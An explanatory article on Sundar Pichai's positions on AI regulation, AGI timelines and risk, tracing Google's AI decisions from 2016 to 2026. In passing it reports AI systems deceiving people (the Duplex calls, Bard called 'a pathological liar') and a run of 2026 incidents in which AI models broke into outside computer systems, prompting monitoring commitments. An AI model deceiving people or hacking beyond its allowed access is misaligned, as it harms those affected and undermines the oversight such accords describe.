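# Sundar Pichai on AI regulation, AGI timelines and p(doom)

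## Who is Sundar Pichai, and how has Google's handling of AI changed under him?

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and of Alphabet, the holding company that owns it. He grew up in Chennai, India, and studied metallurgical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur before earning a master's degree at Stanford and an MBA at the Wharton School. He joined Google in 2004 and became known for his work on Chrome, the web browser Google launched in 2008. Later he also ran Android, Google's phone operating system. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made him chief executive of Google in 2015. He took over Alphabet as well in December 2019, when they gave up their management jobs.

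Pichai runs one of the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Google's are called Gemini. Interviewers often ask him when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do the wide range of cognitive tasks humans can, about as well. They also ask about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilization. Unlike most people who get these questions, Pichai can act on his answers. He spends an hour a week reviewing how much computing power each project and team at Google uses, according to PPC Land, a trade news site for online advertising.

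### "AI-first" and the comparison with fire

In his April 2016 letter to Alphabet's shareholders, Pichai wrote that the world would move from "mobile first" to "AI first". Google, which had spent years redesigning its products around the phone, would now build them around machine learning, starting with Search, translation and a new voice assistant.

The decision also meant making hardware. In April 2026, Pichai recalled on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that speech recognition had begun to work well but Google did not have enough chips to offer it to two billion people. Google designed its own chip for neural networks, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and announced it in 2016 along with plans for AI data centers. A year later, Google researchers who wanted better machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind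 nearly all of today's large language models. Pichai traces his conviction about AI to 2012, when the Google engineer Jeff Dean showed him a neural network that could recognize a cat.

Pichai's best-known line about AI comes from a 2018 town hall, where he called it "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". He was still using the comparison five years later on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, as Prakash (2023) noted in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*. People tend to quote the line as a boast and leave out the warning that followed in 2018. Fire "kills people, too", Pichai said, and humanity had to overcome its downsides before it could enjoy the benefits. He thought AI called for the same concern.

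He gave fuller reasons in June 2025 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He granted that electricity and the internet also affected nearly everything, but he thinks AI is different because it is improving very fast with no clear ceiling and because it speeds up creation itself, including the creation of better AI (recursive self-improvement). He wondered aloud whether this was recency bias, and remembered thinking after an operation that anesthesia must be the greatest invention ever. The point about creation is the strongest of his reasons, because fire cannot improve itself. But it is only a reason to expect large effects, which could be bad. People also learned to live with fire by trial and error over a very long time, which is hard to do with a technology that changes every few months.

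Part of his optimism comes from his childhood. Pichai told Fridman that his family waited five years for a telephone. Before then, he would travel two hours to a hospital to collect blood test results, hear that they were not ready, and travel two hours back. With the phone, that became a five-minute call. During a drought, he and his brother queued for water that came by truck, about eight buckets per household. These stories of new technology immediately improving life explain his outlook well enough, but the telephone is a limited guide to AI because AI's makers worry about losing control of it.

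### The cautious years

In May 2018 Pichai played an audience of developers two recordings of Duplex, a system that made phone calls for its user. In one it booked a haircut, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" like a person, and the woman at the salon gave no sign that she knew she was talking to a machine. The audience cheered. After critics called it deception, Google promised within days that Duplex would identify itself on calls, and the version it released to the public did. In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its own AI work.

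Google waited longer to release LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. Pichai presented it in May 2021 with sample dialogues in which the model responded as the planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. The public could not use it until 2022, when Google let people try a restricted version through an app called AI Test Kitchen. That same year, Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient.

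Google held back what was in effect an early ChatGPT. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic", and that Google had no complete version trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. He added that years of measuring search quality had given the company a higher standard for release. He conceded that Google may have missed a signal. The jumps between successive models were easier to see in computer code than in ordinary language, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could see them because of its work with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

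Pichai gave this flattering account of his own decisions years later, but people with no reason to flatter him partly support it. Two of LaMDA's main developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company, and *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that Google executives had refused to let them release LaMDA on grounds of safety and fairness. So the caution was real, but it was also partly meant to protect a very profitable search engine from a product that made things up.

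Google was less receptive to caution from critics inside the company. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, co-wrote a paper arguing that large language models absorb the prejudices in their training text, use a lot of energy, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions for staying at the company. Google treated her reply as a resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter.

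A week later, Pichai wrote to staff. He apologized that Gebru's departure had led some of them to doubt their place at Google, and he promised a review of how it happened. He did not say that the company had been wrong to part with her, and Gebru replied that he had not apologized for what it did to her. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. After the review, Google changed some of its procedures for staff departures, but it had lost both leaders of the team responsible for raising such objections less than two years before it began to rush its AI work.

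### ChatGPT and the turn to speed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had reassigned teams to work on AI products. Pichai said the following March that he had not issued a code red himself. In December 2022 Dean, by then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. But in January 2023 the *Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a faster track for reviews.

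The fear was that chatbots answering questions directly could make a page of links, and the advertisements beside them, unnecessary. Prakash called the race "existential for Google" for that reason.

Pichai announced Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, on February 6, 2023. In promotional material, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after the mistake came out. Google still opened Bard to the public in March, and Pichai warned employees that "things will go wrong". In April, Bloomberg reported that staff who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of AI governance had overruled her own team's risk assessment, which found Bard unready. She said senior leaders had made the decision and had approved only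 a limited experiment. Either way, Google released Bard despite the kind of objection that had kept it from releasing LaMDA.

Later that April, Pichai merged Google's two main AI laboratories: Google Brain, which had developed inside the company, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind had remained somewhat separate, and its founders had spent years asking for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and Pichai said that pooling talent and computing power would speed up progress.

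Pichai described the new unit's purpose as the "bold and responsible" development of AI, and the phrase became Google's motto for the year. The motto is hard to object to, but it leaves out the difficult part, which is what to do when the two aims conflict, as they had with Bard. In July the company joined other developers in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

Three embarrassments followed within six months. In December 2023 Google published a video in which Gemini seemed to chat aloud with a person about drawings and objects as they appeared. Google's staff had actually given the model still images and written prompts, then edited the result. Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini, publicly defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that the team had shortened them for brevity.

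In February 2024, Gemini's image generator, which Google had tuned to show a diverse range of people, produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable", that "we got it wrong", and that the company would change its launch process and do more testing before release.

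In May 2024 Google put AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, at the top of search results across the United States. Some recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza and eating a small rock a day for good health. The head of Search, Liz Reid, explained that the system had drawn on jokes and satire, and listed the fixes. Pichai had acknowledged to *The Verge* that same month that hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, was still unsolved and in some ways an inherent feature of them. So he knew about the flaw when he put the technology at the top of the world's most used search engine, three months after promising a better launch process.

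### Spending in 2026

When asked in July 2024 whether Google was spending too much on AI, Pichai told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He reasoned that Google could use spare data centers for its other businesses, whereas a company that fell behind in AI might not catch up.

This reasoning makes business sense as long as Google can find a use for the spare capacity and can afford to wait. But it covers only the risk to Google, and its rivals' leaders can all reason the same way. If they do, every company will build as fast as it can without considering how that speed might harm the public.

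Alphabet's planned capital expenditure has kept growing. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the company intended to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion that year, most of it on AI infrastructure. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that the figure had once been about $30 billion. Alphabet raised the 2026 forecast to between $180 billion and $190 billion in the spring and to between $195 billion and $205 billion in July, according to *谷歌(GOOGL.US)Q2云营收暴涨82%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. In October, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed its forecast, with about $200 billion expected for 2026 and $300 billion for 2027.

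Pichai attributes these sums partly to demand, saying that Google cannot build fast enough for its customers. When an interviewer suggested that Google believed less in AGI than its rivals did, he pointed to the spending and said that nobody does this without thinking "about the curve a certain way". This implies that the spending is also a bet on much more capable AI.

The financial results so far are mixed. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, doubled its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion. But Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was $51.4 billion, about 40% of its revenue, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was minus $9.1 billion. In June the company had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, partly to pay for this spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on the day it reported the results.

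Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that the AI boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including Google, would be immune if a bubble burst. He compared it with the early internet, which attracted far too much investment but still changed the world. Three months later, at a summit in India, he defended Alphabet's plans against talk of a bubble and said that the build-out was moving "10 times faster" than earlier industrial revolutions. The two positions are compatible, because AI could be as important as he believes and many of its investors could still lose their money.

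### The August 2026 reorganization

On August 5, 2026, Pichai told staff that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind, in a memo that Google published as Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'* set out the details. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. His deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app, reporting directly to Pichai. Dean left after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran engineer, and Google is investing in it.

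Pichai explained that Hassabis wanted to give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. He cited Hassabis's remark that the company stood in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. Hassabis gave a similar reason in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), by the Indian news agency ANI, calling AGI "close at hand" and saying he wanted time for the big picture. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that he also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

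People inside Google gave Reuters a more commercial explanation, published in The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Gemini briefly led its competitors in November 2025, then fell behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In April, Brin told hundreds of employees that Google DeepMind had to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months. The day after the memo, staff learned that some teams would move out of DeepMind into the main company. Commentators quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026) suspected a falling-out among Google's leaders, or saw a shift from science towards making money.

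The suspicion of a quarrel comes from unnamed sources. The commercial pressure is much better documented, and it doesn't contradict what Hassabis said about his own wishes. The reason for the delay may be the most telling detail. Google held LaMDA back in 2021 partly because it produced toxic text, but according to Reuters's sources, it held a model back in 2026 because the model was worse than its rivals at tasks such as coding.

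### What Pichai stands to gain

Pichai has a large financial interest in how people answer questions about AI regulation, AGI and catastrophe. Advertising brought in $82.0 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. AI could either strengthen that business or replace it. Pichai says it is strengthening it, and in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) he credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. However, search revenue grew 12% that quarter, down from 19% in the first. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so it can profit even when a competitor succeeds. Its stakes in Anthropic, the rocket company SpaceX and other firms gained about $99 billion on paper in the second quarter and lost $8.7 billion in the third. Pichai's own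 wealth is tied to Alphabet's performance, as stock awards made up about $218 million of his $226 million pay in 2022.

A law that made Google wait for permission before releasing a model would delay the income that is supposed to pay for its data centers. Pichai can defend that spending more easily by telling investors that AI will soon do far more, whereas a high p(doom) estimate from him would give legislators a reason to stop it. Stronger rules can sometimes serve his interests, because Alphabet can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a small competitor cannot. Alphabet may well prefer a moderate national law to a strict one or to fifty different state laws.

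## What rules for AI has Pichai supported?

Pichai has argued since 2020 that governments should regulate AI. But almost all the rules he has signed Google up to have been voluntary public commitments that no law enforces. His calls for binding law stayed general until June 2026, when Google published a detailed plan for a regulator.

| Date | What Pichai or Google backed | Who it would bind | Enforceable? |
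|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | AI Principles | Google | No |
| January 2020 | Sector-by-sector AI laws | Companies using AI | Yes, if passed |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven companies at first | No |
| September 2024 | EU AI Pact | Companies that sign | No |
| November 2025 | National rules in place of a state patchwork | AI companies in the US | Yes, if passed |
| May 2026 | Government testing of models | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | No power to block a release |
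| June 2026 | A frontier AI regulator | Developers of frontier models | Yes, if created |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies | No |

### Google's own rules

In 2017 Google began working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze footage from military drones. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

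Pichai published Google's AI Principles on June 7, 2018. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and keeping AI under human control, and four kinds of application that Google promised not to pursue. Three were weapons, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The fourth was technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google allowed itself to proceed where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

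Pichai called these "concrete standards", but nobody outside Google could enforce them. The weapons clause covered technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. Google could have argued that Maven itself fell outside the clause, because labeling objects in drone footage is a step removed from firing at them. Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

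Google tried to add some outside scrutiny in March 2019 with the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), eight outsiders who would advise it on the ethics of its AI work but have no power to stop a project. More than 2,000 employees demanded that Google remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it and did not replace it with a similar public body.

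On February 4, 2025, Google rewrote the principles and dropped all four exclusions. It kept a general promise to use human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, explained the change in a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly. They cited a global competition for AI leadership, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

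In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC objected that Google had replaced firm commitments with vague language. An AFP report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to some military or intelligence work in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

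Google's reasons may justify helping a democratic country's army, but they don't explain why Google dropped the clause on surveillance. That clause ruled out only surveillance that breaks international norms, and a democracy can compete with China without such surveillance.

### From existing rules to "too important not to"

In September 2019, Pichai told the *Financial Times* that existing laws might be enough for much of AI, with new rules for particular industries as needed. He wanted "smart regulation" and warned against "rushing into it in a way that prevents innovation and research", according to Biometric Update's *Google CEO suggests little new regulation needed for AI*. He thought questions such as algorithmic bias needed more research first.

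Four months later he wrote in the same newspaper that AI was "too important not to" be regulated. ITPro's *Google CEO says it's time to regulate AI* summarized the op-ed's proposals, which were closer to the 2019 interview than the new slogan suggests. He said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, could serve as a foundation. He thought governments could extend existing rules for medical devices to AI heart monitors, but would need new ones for self-driving cars. He also said that companies' own principles were not enough and that the market should not decide how people use AI.

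These laws would have applied to Google, whose sister company Waymo makes self-driving cars. GDPR is a demanding model because regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for breaking it, and they had already fined Google. But Pichai named no penalties or new regulator, and ITPro noted that Google had spent more on lobbying in 2018 than any other technology company.

On the day the op-ed appeared, Pichai gave a speech in Brussels, weeks before the EU was due to present its plans for AI legislation. Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, reported that he called it "critical" for the EU and the US to align their rules and wanted a "proportionate approach". A company that expects a law has good reason to help shape it, so his support for regulation in principle is weak evidence that he wanted strict rules.

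He was bolder about facial recognition. The European Commission was considering a ban of up to five years on its use in public places. Pichai said governments should deal with the technology soon and that a "waiting period" might come first, though he left the decision to them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, opposed a ban. This may be the most restrictive binding rule Pichai has spoken in favor of, but it would have affected Google relatively little, because Google had already chosen not to sell general-purpose facial recognition. The Commission dropped the idea of a ban the following month.

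### The promises of 2023

By May 2023 ChatGPT had made AI regulation an urgent political subject. Pichai had already said that a proposed pause in AI development could not work without governments. In a second *Financial Times* op-ed that month, he wrote that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well", and called for cooperation between the US and Europe. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, discussed the op-ed alongside a post that OpenAI's leaders published the same day. Their proposal was more specific than Pichai's. They suggested an international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

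Governments did not yet have AI laws to apply, so they asked companies for voluntary commitments. In May 2023, President Biden and Vice President Harris met Pichai and the chief executives of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on safeguards, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July, Google and six other companies promised in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, protect the models from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Each company decided how much testing was enough, and the government could not punish one that fell short.

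Five days after the July announcement, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices. In September Pichai attended a closed meeting in Washington that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for technology executives, labor leaders and researchers. Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand. They could agree easily because he hadn't asked what that role should be. Congress passed no general AI law as a result of the meeting.

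In May 2023, Pichai met Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the AI Act, and they agreed to work on a voluntary "AI Pact", under which companies would start following some of the Act's rules before they took effect. More than 100 companies, including Google, had signed it by September 2024. The Act itself is binding and allows large fines. In July 2025, Google also signed the EU's code of practice, which gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the Act. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned at the time that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

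### One national law

Pichai's speeches to governments have since emphasized opportunity more. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said AI could bring a "golden age of innovation". The US vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation there, and the US and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration. A year later in New Delhi, Pichai (2026) said in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* that governments have a role in "setting important rules of the road and addressing key risks", but he did not say what the rules should be. Most of the speech was about investment, science and access to AI in poorer countries.

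In the United States, Pichai has called for AI to be regulated nationally rather than state by state. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported the next month that Google, OpenAI and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In November, Pichai told *Fox News Sunday* that more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures. "How do you cope with those varied regulations," he asked, and how could American companies then compete with China? Fox Business' *Google CEO calls for national AI regulation to compete with China* covered the interview, in which he said guardrails would be "better done at the national level".

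Pichai has a point about regulating AI at the federal level. A model works the same way in Ohio as in Texas, and only the federal government has the intelligence agencies needed to judge whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. But the figure of 1,000 refers to bills, most of which never become law, and many of them concern narrower subjects such as deepfakes. The comparison with China is weaker still, because China has binding national rules and requires companies to submit public chatbots to a security assessment before launch. China's example may support having a single set of rules, but it doesn't support light regulation.

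The more serious objection is that federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, can take effect before Congress has written any replacement. Some supporters ask for this. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) called for a limited period of preemption "while a durable national framework is developed". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new rulemaking agency, and the technology industry praised the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that could have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to techyes' *A new bipartisan framework could preempt state AI laws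 for three years* (2026).

In September 2026 the sponsors of the frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California warned that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Their statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), asked AI developers to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, and added that this should not replace state or federal action. It did not discuss preemption. But if the sponsors are right about AI's speed, suspending the few existing binding rules for three years while Congress works on better ones could leave the public unprotected during the most dangerous years.

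Pichai did not say on Fox that state laws should be removed first, so this charge fits some of his allies better than him. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate that September to solve the problem by setting a federal minimum that states can add to. This would remove the gap but preserve the variety of rules that Pichai complained about. He has asked for national rules, but so far he has not said whether avoiding a gap or having uniform rules matters more to him.

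Google's record on state AI laws is mixed. The company says it has supported laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. But *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that it was seeking loopholes in the consumer chatbot laws it was helping to write.

### Google's plan for a regulator

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) described the national rules the company wanted. It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal department would oversee. In *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Walker compared FARO with FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

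Companies that had developed a frontier model would have to join the FARO. At first, a frontier model could mean any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Later, the definition would depend on what a model can do, especially whether it could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each member would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and corresponding precautions. Before releasing a substantially new model, it would attest that it had followed the framework, and outside auditors would check its procedures once a year. Once the FARO had agreed on technical standards, auditors could begin testing the models against them.

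This is much stronger than anything Google signed in 2023, because bodies like FINRA can write binding rules and punish members. The early stage is weak because a procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass. Auditors would also report confidentially, after giving the company a chance to respond to their findings.

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, criticized the proposed board, on which industry representatives would sit beside independent directors and weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator has to be able to delay a product, which is harder if its purpose includes speed. Gondwe did not reject the plan but asked for a board with a public-interest majority, funding guaranteed by law, and public summaries of the audits. These changes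 would address much of the conflict of interest while keeping the expertise, so Google's response would be a good test of how independent it wants the regulator to be.

He also objected that Google reserves new institutions for dramatic dangers and leaves everyday AI mostly to existing law. His example was a local newsroom that loses readers, and so advertising income, when search engines and chatbots summarize its reporting. Google has an obvious interest there, since its AI Overviews produce such summaries. The white paper does ask Congress for some new duties on ordinary AI products, such as disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient. It also calls for mandatory watermarks on AI-generated content, citing Google's own tool, SynthID, as an example.

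### Testing and the September accord

On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, that let government staff evaluate their models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers may supply versions with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) described product improvements as voluntary, so officials could find a serious danger and still have to rely on the company to act on it.

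The next commitment followed a run of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. On September 29, Pichai, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the terms. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

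Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said, "It's all self-regulating." The accord created no regulator or legal duties, though the signatories accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential" and said the president had asked the industry "to step up", according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). He compared the new processes to large corporations' financial controls.

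The comparison weakens the case for the accord because American companies' financial controls are not voluntary. Since 2002 the law has required chief executives of listed companies to certify their accounts, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime. A federally supervised board inspects the auditors. Google itself had cited that board in June as a precedent for the FARO, so Pichai knew the accord lacked this kind of oversight.

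Trump argued that companies have enough reason to prevent failures because their reputations are at stake. Google was cautious with LaMDA because of its reputation, but then released Bard because it feared losing to a competitor. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the accord but called it only "a start". Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

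Manyika sounded more worried than Pichai had at the White House. In early October, *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) covered an interview in which Manyika said that any existential risk deserved to be taken seriously and that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks". Taken literally, this means that Google should slow down whenever its safety work falls behind, but he did not say who would decide when that had happened. Hassabis has at times been more specific about institutions. In February 2025 he suggested an international research center for AGI modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, alongside a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Google's June plan relied instead on a US body, which would approve models and whose decisions other countries would ideally accept.

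Congress now has several frontier AI bills to consider, and there is no public sign that Google supports or opposes any of them. Google has, however, endorsed a series of bills on preparing workers for AI, including the AI Workforce PREPARE Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would help the government study how AI affects jobs.

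## When does Pichai expect artificial general intelligence?

Pichai's clearest date for AGI is "slightly after" 2030, which he gave in June 2025. In 2026 he has said only that AGI is coming sooner rather than later. He also thinks the date matters less than people suppose, because AI will change society enormously whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

### The steeper hill

In December 2024, at *The New York Times*'s DealBook Summit, Pichai said that AI progress would get harder in 2025. "The low-hanging fruit is gone," he said, and "the hill is steeper". Developers had made large gains by training models with more computing power, but he thought the next stage would need deeper breakthroughs. He still expected models to get better at reasoning and at carrying out a series of actions reliably.

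He had good grounds for this. In pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text, and developers track its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that using ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by only about 11%. Each further cut of that size therefore takes far more computing power than the one before.

Progress seems to have become easier since early 2026. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss that November, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Pichai's forecast was about 2025, which falls in the slower period, so METR's result doesn't refute it,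 but it is evidence against applying the forecast to later years. The data measure how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code, so they can't show how fast Google's Gemini has improved.

Pichai sounded more confident within six months. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, he said he saw "significant headroom" in pretraining, in the training that follows it, and in letting models compute for longer before they answer. The main limit was computing power. He said Google could build a larger model than the ones it sold, but it would be slow and expensive to run. The models people use most may therefore be a few months behind the best Google can make. If Google builds AGI, the public may not get to use it until later.

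### Jagged intelligence

When Fridman asked whether AGI was possible by 2030, Pichai first offered another label, artificial jagged intelligence (AJI). He thought the term might have come from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. A jagged system does some hard things very well but still fails at easy ones. Pichai's examples of such failures were arithmetic errors and miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they don't process spelling the way a person does.

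Pichai said he saw "glimpses" of AGI when he rode in a Waymo car through a crowded San Francisco street, and when he asked questions of Astra, Google's prototype assistant that can see through a phone's camera. In a clip on the podcast, someone asks Astra what a skinny building is doing in the neighborhood, and it answers that the object is a street light. Other moments convinced Pichai that AGI was still far off.

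The strawberry example is dated, but jaggedness still affects how to read any AGI date. Pichai's definition requires AI to match people across a wide range of tasks, so a system qualifies only when its weakest skills reach that level. It can become dangerous or start to replace workers earlier, because those effects depend on its strongest skills. An AI could be better than nearly any human at breaking into computers and still not be AGI because it cannot plan a long project. It is therefore consistent for Pichai to expect AGI after 2030 but enormous disruption before then. He told Fridman that by 2030 society would be dealing with the good and bad consequences "in a big way".

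Pichai recalled that DeepMind's founders had talked in 2010 of reaching AGI in about 20 years, and he thought they would narrowly miss that date. Hassabis had given a similar estimate, just after 2030, on stage at Google's developer conference two weeks earlier. Brin, who was on stage with him, said before 2030.

In May 2026 Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, asked Pichai again. Pichai said AGI was coming sooner rather than later but named no year. In the transcript, the "three to five years" that PPC Land (2026) attributed to Pichai is part of Patel's question. Pichai said that in three years it wouldn't matter whether he and Patel called the technology AGI, "because it'll be very, very powerful and we have to prepare for it". He added that the frontier labs agreed AI was advancing faster than most outsiders realized.

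### Does the date matter?

Pichai is right about preparing society. Translators lose work when AI translates well, whether or not the same AI can drive a car, and a government that waits for AGI before helping them will be years late. The meaning of "AGI" has also become less clear. An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined it as a system that could earn about $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with human abilities.

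But a definition can matter financially to the same two companies. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

Laws and safety rules need thresholds too. Google's plan for a regulator starts from a fixed amount of training computation, because no court could enforce a rule that applied to "very, very powerful" AI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, calls for stronger precautions once a model substantially speeds up AI development compared with the historical rate, and someone has to decide when that has happened. None of these rules needs the word AGI, so Pichai could drop the label and keep the thresholds. Yet he told Patel that Google was working on a formal public definition of AGI, which suggests that he sees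 some use for the label.

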